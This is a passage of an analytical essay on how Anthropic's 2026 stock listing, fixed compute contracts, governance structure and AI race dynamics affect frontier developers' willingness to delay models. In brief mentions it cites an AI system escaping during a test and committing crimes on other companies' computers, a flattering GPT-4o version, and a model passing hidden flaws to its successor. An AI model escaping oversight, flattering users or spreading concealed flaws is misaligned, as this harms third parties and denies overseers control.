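Neither company stopped selling its existing models, and developers kept releasing new ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its pause, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. GPT-6.1 Astra was the exception among the launches. Most of the restraint applied to training and testing, where the incidents had happened and where a short pause has little effect on sales.

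### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Dario Amodei responded to the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for the whole industry to slow down. Coxon had resigned earlier that month and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

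Amodei proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that they coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators whatever its competitors did, but made no such commitment to slow down alone. In a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi also found that Anthropic would accept evaluators by itself but considered the other steps worthwhile only if the whole industry took part.

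Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If a slowdown depends on every company taking part, one company's reluctance can be enough to block it.

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take its customers and set the pace. Its condition follows from that argument. The argument is weaker against a delay of a few weeks than against a long halt, because large customers take time to change suppliers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had just paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

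Giving outside evaluators access costs little and doesn't by itself delay development, but it could make the other steps easier. Companies that agree to slow down need to know whether their rivals are doing the same, and an outsider who can see the training runs could check.

### Safety and rivals in the prospectus

Anthropic had started preparing to sell shares before the incidents. On 1 June, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the regulator (Anthropic, 2026). The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. On the cover, Anthropic says its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

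Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, whose kind of business is longer established. Several of the warnings concern the financial cost of caution. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities in order to serve its public purpose, even at shareholders' expense in the near term. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that the company might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

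These warnings give Anthropic's managers some room to delay a launch, because a shareholder who sued over it would have to explain why they bought shares after being told to expect delays. But the warnings do not require any delay. Thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which quotes the warning, reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, after OpenAI cut its prices to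 a fifth of their previous level in July.

The 80% figure overstates what a delay would cost. Customers move to a new Claude model partly because Anthropic offers one, and many would keep using the old model if its successor were late. They would be more likely to leave if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of the effect. Revenue grew by 47%, down from about 144% in the second quarter. Thezvi attributes the slower growth mainly to users' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, and also to customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept data from its Fable model. Anthropic also paused risky training for several weeks that quarter, but this would mostly affect later models. After Opus 5.5 appeared in late September, the run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in a month, according to NDTV Profit's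 *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Sales seem to have depended much more on the quality of the newest model than on that summer's safety measures.

### Using Claude to build the next Claude

Thezvi summarizes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI, which then develops the next generation. He says Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

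Anthropic warns investors that the same plan could go badly wrong. A model that helps build its successor might pass on its flaws, which would be hard to detect or repair, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was a governance problem rather than an ordinary technology risk, because investors would be paying for more autonomous AI that the company admitted might advance faster than its safety work.

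In an amendment filed on 2 November, Anthropic added that its internal estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that meeting this definition would trigger extra safety rules. This passage is harder to dismiss as legal caution, because a company adds such a statement a week after its first filing when something specific has changed or when its lawyers or the regulator think investors need to know it.

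The two promises to delay that remain in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concern AI of roughly this kind, but both depend on the company's competitors. Because OpenAI and Google are so close behind, Anthropic could probably cross the threshold without having to stop.

### How fixed commitments make a delay expensive

Press reports gave very different totals for the computing power Anthropic had agreed to buy. In its October filing, the company disclosed commitments of at least $518 billion over ten years, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian report that relays Reuters. About 80% of this, or roughly $414 billion, was in commitments that Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay even if it did not use the capacity. That is close to the $417 billion that Yeni Şafak reports.

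The total in the November amendment was $895.4 billion because it included leases and contracts signed after September, some of which run much longer. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that Anthropic left the table of its obligations blank in five confidential amendments and in the first public filing. It also reports that Anthropic may owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without a fixed price. Investors got the full figures 17 days before trading began.

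Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's competing AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is nearly half of Anthropic's monthly revenue at its October run rate.

Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use and have made no comparable promise to the company. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo. Their spending could also fall. The New Republic reports that two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

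A simplified example shows how this mismatch affects a delayed release. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion is about $6.75 billion a month. The $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year of September is about $17.7 billion a quarter, all of which the example treats as fixed. The other three numbers are invented. Suppose other costs are $1 billion a month, and revenue grows by 10% a month if a new model comes out on time but falls by 5% a month if it is late.

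cash left = revenue − compute payments − other costs

| Over three months | Release on time | Release three months late |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $24.6 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Compute payments | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Other costs | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cash left | $3.9 billion | −$2.4 billion |

The delay turns a surplus into a shortfall, a difference of $6.3 billion. If the compute bill fell in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would pay $13.2 billion for compute in the second case and have $2.1 billion left, so the delay would cost $1.8 billion. The delay costs more than three times as much because the compute contracts are fixed.

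Anthropic could keep more freedom by renting computing power for short periods, but it would pay more. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts. That spending and a $2.0 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations were the two main reasons an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

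A single late model would not bankrupt Anthropic. It already had more than $130 billion in reserve and raised more than $100 billion in November. On the assumptions above, a year's delay would leave it about $24 billion short, which it could cover from its reserves. Investors' money gives Anthropic more freedom to wait, which suggests that raising capital does not only push a company to hurry. That freedom shrinks each time Anthropic uses the same money to support another long contract.

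### The listing of 19 November

On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion privately. The total of $107.3 billion made it the largest listing on record. The banks that managed the sale could buy another 147 million shares, which is why the public part was later counted as 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion.

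At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.5 trillion including those that employees and others had a right to receive, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). WGCU reported that the shares began trading at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. At the close, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion.

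Investors sought nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. They were evidently willing to buy into a company that had paused risky training, called for an industry-wide slowdown and warned them that it might delay its products. They may have thought that safety would help Anthropic win customers, or doubted that it would ever delay a product for long. The price is consistent with either belief. Rapid growth was also reason enough to buy for investors who had never read the warnings.

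At the Nasdaq's opening bell, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He called the promise unequivocal and attached no condition about competitors. The promise goes further than the essay and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which both make important steps depend on what others do. But Amodei made it in a speech and set no test for when Anthropic would be confident enough, so outsiders would find it hard to show that he had broken it.

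Amodei explained on CNBC the same day what pacing meant in practice. He compared recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build the model properly. At 90, the company would still be moving faster than it did before.

The Los Angeles Times reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. In February, Amodei had estimated that coding models made the company's work only 15–20% faster. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they suggest that AI's contribution has grown rapidly.

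A company working at twice its earlier pace could stop all work for six weeks and still do about 77% more in a year than before. Pauses as short as those of 2026 can give staff time to fix a specific fault, such as a badly isolated test, but they cannot offset an acceleration of that size. METR's finding is not evidence that sales or publicity caused the acceleration, since a company with no customers would also want tools that doubled the speed of its research. But commercial success does pay for the computing power those tools use.

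A public company also has to publish its results every quarter, so investors will soon see how any delay to a model affects sales. Amodei called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". On the day of the listing, a protester outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters carried a sign reading "I urge you to urge me to stop", a line from a television sketch about Amodei.

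### Who can delay a launch

Anthropic designed its voting structure to keep ordinary shareholders from deciding such conflicts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control:

| Who | Power that could affect a launch | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and managers | Run the company and prepare releases | The board |
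| Board of directors | Can postpone a launch or replace the chief executive | Whoever elects the directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | Founders and employees acting together |
| The seven founders | Hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | The board majority, on matters the board decides |
| Public shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9% | The founders |

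The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. It is meant to have five members with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei or block a model's release themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the model could easily launch before they finished.

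The founders' power comes from a single share with no claim on profits, held by a company they own together. Each remaining founder gets one vote on how to use the share. If a simple majority decides, four people can outvote all the public shareholders. Dario and Daniela Amodei each own only about 1.3% of Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Ordinary shareholders therefore could not force a faster launch or stop a launch they considered reckless.

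Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees' votes on such questions depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This is an advantage of the arrangement, because people who have given away much of their stake gain less from a hurried launch. But the Trust was supposed to check people with money at stake, and thezvi regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

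Anthropic's founders have a large financial stake in the company. They sold shares worth about $2 billion in the offering, and Dario Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion by the end of the first day of trading. All seven have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their financial incentive, but the pledge is voluntary. They also left OpenAI over safety and held back the release of the first Claude. As long as they stay, whether Anthropic delays a profitable model will depend mostly on their judgement.

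According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Impatient investors would then need several years to replace the directors they can vote on, and the Trust would still choose most of the board.

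Google and Amazon own roughly a tenth of Anthropic each, but their shares carry no general voting rights. Their influence comes from their business with Anthropic, which made 47% of its 2025 revenue through their cloud platforms and depends on both for computing power. If Anthropic delays a launch, they can still charge it for the chips in the meantime.

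## When competition lowers safety and when it raises it

Anthropic's main reason for not slowing down alone is that less careful rivals would take its place. Researchers have studied this kind of problem with simple mathematical models. In some of them competition makes companies less careful, and in others it makes them spend more on safety.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

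μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the full gap in ability between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a tenth of that gap if μ is 10.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

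Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own victory is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

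If the gain is larger, every team cuts its safety. They stop when the gain and loss are equal, which gives the equilibrium:

*s* = μ ÷ (*ne*), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and *e* are both 1, safety is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. These percentages follow from the chosen values and are not estimates of the real danger.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x* ÷ (*ne* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

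| What each team knows | μ = 1, *e* = 1: two teams | Five teams | μ = 5, *e* = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it in one case in the table, where teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

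In every column, the race is more dangerous when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. Frontier developers can test one another's released models and read one another's benchmark scores, so they are probably closest to the bottom row. Publicity about a new model can therefore add to the danger by showing rivals how close they are, even if it raises no money.

Hype could also raise *n* by persuading investors to fund more developers, but it can lower *n* too. For example, Anthropic's claim in 2023 that the leaders would soon be too far ahead to catch might have discouraged newcomers.

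Financial stakes could raise *e*. A developer with large fixed bills may go bankrupt if a rival takes its customers, which for shareholders is about as bad as an accident that destroys the company. But Google and Amazon each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic and would profit from its success, which gives them a lower *e*. OpenAI once made a promise that fits a low *e*. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), its charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead.

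### An experiment with paired players

To see how people behave in such a race, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. They analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more at once:

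| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

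Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected a separate test of people's risk attitudes to predict their choices, and it did not.

The prize helps explain why people took risks even in the 90% group. In a nine-round game between two players who always choose safety, each earns 59 units. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, that player gains a tiny lead, wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing it all. The expected payoff is about 99 units, so even a careful player has a strong reason to take that risk once.

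In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, a rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next one. When the two players were level and one had just chosen safety, the odds of that player switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. Copying a rival like this resembles the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without such safeguards.

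There is less evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. After both players chose safety in a round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with the player's lead.

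Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people would have been safer without one. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, and chief executives may behave differently when the risk falls on strangers. They may also behave differently from people playing online for small sums.

### When customers bear the cost

Competition can raise safety if unsafe products lose money for the companies that use them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

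The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training and negotiates a fee with each client. The clients can then pay for more training on their own data before they compete for customers. Accidents add to a client's costs:

accident cost per unit sold = *b* ÷ *N*^β

Here *N* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* is the cost per unit when *N* is 1, and β shows how quickly more data reduces accidents.

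A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors. Each client therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. With five clients, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, his formulas imply that clients aim for about 53% more safety data than they would choose as a group. But adding competitors also reduces what each client earns. With the same product similarity and β, clients aim for 17% less safety data when there are five of them than when there are two.

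The developer has its own reason to invest, because one improvement helps every client and all of them can be charged for it. But it negotiates with each client separately and receives only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little. If clients pay by usage, as most of Anthropic's customers do, fiercer competition among them also lowers the developer's spending.

Tsoy's result is therefore encouraging mainly about the clients. His main analysis has only one developer, so it doesn't show that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either of them more careful. He also assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful, which removes the conflict between safety and speed that the race model depends on. He leaves out catastrophic risks.

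### Harms that fall on other people

Whether the market rewards safety depends largely on who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that harm customers from those that harm third parties. A coding tool that crashes a client's systems harms a customer, who can demand compensation or buy from someone else. Trout also describes an AI system that escapes during a test and commits crimes on other companies' computers. The victims in that case may never have bought anything from the developer. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to this scenario.

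Customers can reward safety only if they recognise it. Trout cites economic research in which companies take less care when buyers know less about a product's dangers. Business clients may quickly notice false legal advice, but the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it. A person who wants help with a biological weapon is an even worse judge of public safety, because that customer wants a dangerous answer.

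Liability law can offset some of the pressure that competition puts on safety. In the simplest economic models, competition does not reduce the care companies take to avoid harming third parties, as long as they must pay for the harm they cause. Competition can reduce that care when safety research has high initial costs and rivals can copy the results, or when other investments earn more. Both conditions fit frontier AI fairly well. A company that develops and publishes a new safety method bears the full cost, while its competitors get much of the benefit.

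Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study found that companies invested more in pollution control when they had fewer competitors, but later research contradicted that finding.

### Companies fighting to survive

A company can fail because it sells too little or because an accident ruins it. Trout describes work by Evans and Gilpatric, who found that the more pressing of these threats determines how careful a company is. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two companies consider skipping a month of safety tests to release a product sooner:

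| | Struggling company | Secure company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure from weak sales | 20%, falling to 17% | 2%, falling to 1.7% |
| Risk of ruin from an accident | 1%, rising to 2% | 1%, rising to 2% |
| Total risk of failure | 21%, falling to 19% | 3%, rising to 3.7% |

Skipping the tests raises the struggling company's chance of survival and lowers the secure company's, but it doubles the danger to the public in both cases. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, companies that mainly fear being sued can even take more care than is efficient.

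Real companies fit this pattern to some extent. Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. These companies may have been gambling for survival, but they may instead have lacked the money for repairs and training.

Rare disasters are also easy for managers to neglect. People often treat very small probabilities as zero, and a manager may stay for only a few years while investors judge the company every quarter. Trout proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance, because the premiums would turn a distant danger into a regular bill. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in that solution, but the research he cites on survival and short-term thinking predates the AI insurance industry.

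By this reasoning, raising money can make a developer safer, because a company with reserves as large as Anthropic's can survive a delayed model. But the fear of going out of business can't fully explain careless decisions, since Google was highly profitable when it accepted more risk to compete with ChatGPT.

Trout finds little evidence that the largest developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. This conclusion is reasonable for most accidents, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, which could exceed the roughly $130 billion on its balance sheet. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of the company, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no further reason to be careful once the damage would exceed that amount.

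### Which assumptions fit frontier developers

Some of the safety work that frontier developers do helps sales, and some delays them. Teaching an AI agent to keep to its task makes it more useful, so competition for business customers should encourage that work. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes time and offers most customers nothing. The race model fits this kind of work better. OpenAI squeezed tests of this kind into a week before launching GPT-4o.

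The size of a developer's lead matters too. Leading developers have been overtaking one another every few months, and OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4. Suppose dropping all precautions would save a developer six months and the leader is three months ahead, which is a lead of 0.5 in the units of the race model. If everyone knows this, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 when *e* is 1, but complete safety when *e* is 0.5 or less. The same small lead can therefore be dangerous or harmless, depending on what the companies think they would lose by coming second.

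So far, developers that came second have lost sales, but none of the leaders has been put out of the race. That suggests *e* is well below 1 and makes the race model too pessimistic about ordinary releases. The model would fit much better if AI that improves itself gave one company a permanent lead. Managers who expect this may already act as if only first place matters, whether or not they are right. Fundraising can strengthen this expectation, because the promise of a permanent lead appeals to investors.

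The race model is also too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. A company in fifth place can release a dangerous AI model too. On the other hand, developers release many models and can learn from accidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some of their work in 2026.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team decides alone. They suggest that teams could do better by agreeing to be more careful. Developers have begun to cooperate in modest ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares some safety information. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

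An agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold would address the race more directly. But Felstead warns that fear of competition law could discourage developers from working together even when the public would benefit. US authorities worry about rivals agreeing to restrict output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

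## Whether staff in marketing, sales and fundraising add to the risk

Some people who worry about advanced AI advise against taking commercial jobs at frontier developers. They argue that staff who help such a company succeed also help it build more capable models sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for the dangers.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) applies this argument to most jobs at these companies. It recommends avoiding jobs in marketing, communications, fundraising and sales, among others, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company. 80,000 Hours thinks protecting models from theft is useful at any developer, but that the value of communications work depends on how responsible the company is.

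80,000 Hours' advice on working at leading AI labs has become slightly more cautious. A summary of the original June 2023 version of *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk. The August 2024 revision, the latest substantial one, says this only of "some roles".

80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied anonymously, and their answers were public by May 2023 as *Anonymous advice*. One called fundraising and hyping a developer's results "super leveraged", meaning that one person in such a job can speed up progress a lot. This adviser thought these jobs were probably harmful unless the applicant really supported the company, but did not think it obvious that all work on capabilities did more harm than good. Another adviser objected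 to showing off exciting capabilities or making AI companies look very profitable, because this would attract new competitors.

In *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2023) gave similar advice to AI companies, urging them to avoid unnecessary hype and, by default, to release fewer "flashy demos and breakthrough papers". He hoped people would understand the risks better with time, and feared that too much money would attract careless competitors. He called this his best guess, and accepted that a careful company also had to raise money and recruit staff to remain relevant.

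These sources are not fully independent of one another. 80,000 Hours used the anonymous answers to write its review, and the organization's largest funder is a foundation that Karnofsky co-founded. None of the sources measured how much difference a salesperson or fundraiser makes.

### Whether slower progress would still help

By early 2023, some people thought it was too late to avoid hype because AI was already attracting so much attention and investment. Karnofsky replied that the public quickly forgets a story and that investment could still rise a lot. Investment did rise a lot, but that also means one employee accounts for a much smaller share of it than in 2023.

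Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. That July, he said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that if everyone who shared his fears left AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He expected their leaving to do more harm than good.

He still wanted AI to advance more slowly, and thought a slowdown would be more useful in 2025 than ten years earlier, when people worried about AI would have done little with the extra time. His two positions are compatible, since in 2023 he had advised careful companies to succeed with less hype rather than withdraw. But he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and acknowledged in the interview that he was not neutral.

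Another defence of hype is that it helps society understand what is coming. Karnofsky worried that hype gives people a skewed picture, because they grasp AI's power more easily than how it could go wrong, and may then conclude that people like themselves should build it first. The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview alerted banks to a danger, but it may also have hurried a competitor, since Brin called for Google to move faster after it. Publicists may therefore speed up competitors even when they inform the public.

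Slower progress now could also lead to a faster and more dangerous jump later. This is known as the compute overhang or hardware overhang argument. If the number of AI chips in the world doubles every year, researchers who discover a crucial method three years late would have eight times as many chips to run it on. Society would have less time to get used to weaker versions, and safety researchers would have less time to study them.

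Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, disputes the assumption that the supply of chips would grow anyway. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, an online post and discussion from early 2024, Ellen pointed out that developers had bought so many chips that there was a shortage, which encourages Nvidia and others to make more. 80,000 Hours adds that OpenAI argued for developing AI quickly on similar grounds while Sam Altman was pursuing large ventures to expand computing power. Those ventures cast doubt on Altman's sincerity but do not refute the argument.

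The compute overhang argument is a poor defence of fundraisers in any case, because much of the money they raise pays for more chips. One of the anonymous advisers described a version that defends them better, in which spending more on training now leaves less room for spending to jump when AI becomes most dangerous. That version holds only if spending is approaching a limit that today's successes don't raise. So far, impressive models have helped developers raise even larger sums.

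### Whether someone else would do the job

80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that turning down a sales job at an AI developer may change little because many other people apply. A company usually offers the job to the candidate it thinks will do it best, so the next candidate would probably achieve less. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that developers cannot find enough good people.

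That evidence is more convincing about researchers than about salespeople. 80,000 Hours notes that pay is especially high for technical staff, and many people who have sold other business software could presumably learn to sell AI. A chief executive whom investors trust personally is much harder to replace.

Ellen thinks it is a mistake to consider each applicant alone. He argues that if organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending jobs at these companies, many people would refuse them together, and the public would notice. He would rather the companies hired less talented people. The original review's author replied that even jobs outside safety could be the best next step for some readers, for the experience. Karnofsky's view that the slowdown would be only slight is also a reply to Ellen, though Karnofsky was guessing how other companies would behave.

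80,000 Hours also objects on moral grounds that, according to common sense, someone who believes a job does harm has a strong reason not to do it, even if another person would. This objection does not depend on how able the next candidate is.

### An estimate for one fundraiser and one salesperson

The growth of compute allows a rough estimate of one employee's effect. If the compute used for training grows fivefold a year from a starting amount *C*, then:

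compute after *t* years = *C* × 5^*t*

Suppose a developer's compute is 1% higher than this at every date. It reaches any given level slightly earlier, and the difference depends on the natural logarithms (ln) of the two numbers:

time gained = ln(1.01) ÷ ln(5) = 0.0062 years, or about 2.3 days

Someone who raises an extra 1% of funding every year keeps the company 2.3 days ahead of where it would have been. This lead does not grow each year, and if the extra money stops, later models return to the old schedule.

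To apply this to individual jobs, suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on creating new models, about half of OpenAI's estimated total spending in 2026. Using invented figures for the two jobs, one fundraiser raises $400 million a year for this work, or 1% of the budget. One salesperson sells $20 million of services a year, which leaves $10 million after the cost of serving the customers, or 0.025% of the budget. Suppose also that both sums grow in line with the company, and that 1% more money buys 1% more compute.

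If the company would otherwise have hired someone 80% as effective, only a fifth of each sum is due to the person who took the job. Rivals change the result again. The last two rows of the table assume four developers of equal size and show the average effect on all four:

| Assumption | Fundraiser | Salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would have done the job | 2.3 days | 1.4 hours |
| A replacement would have been 80% as effective | 11 hours | 16 minutes |
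| The same replacement, and half of the extra money would have gone to rivals | 1.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| The same replacement, but all the extra money is new and each rival raises its budget by the same percentage | 11 hours | 16 minutes |

In the third row, the fundraiser brings in $80 million more than the replacement would have, but half of it comes from the other developers. Only $40 million of the combined $160 billion budget is new. If all $80 million came from the other developers, the average acceleration would be zero.

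The estimate could be too high if chips are scarce. It could also be too low, because a better model brings in more revenue and investment, so a small early increase could grow. The largest uncertainty is probably how rivals respond, because the result in the table's fourth row is eight times the result in its third.

Speeding up AI progress by a few minutes or hours can still matter if the danger is great enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point. Speeding up progress by 1.4 hours would then raise that chance by about one in 640,000. With eight billion people at risk, that is about 12,000 expected deaths. The salesperson's two-minute speedup would add about 300.

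Nobody knows whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by one point, ten points or none. If compute overhang is a serious problem, a delay could increase the risk. A delay would also postpone whatever good AI does. The calculation explains why people who expect a catastrophe object to jobs that others consider harmless, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

### The dispute over training from human feedback

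ChatGPT's launch provides a rough check on these figures. In early 2023, two people tried to estimate how far it had brought AI progress forward, during an argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human ratings to train models such as ChatGPT. Many researchers consider RLHF a safety technique because it helps people control a model, but it also makes the model more useful to customers.

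In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. He argued that safety research usually causes only a small part of progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed it up.

A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The critic believed that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that these effects together were worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities.

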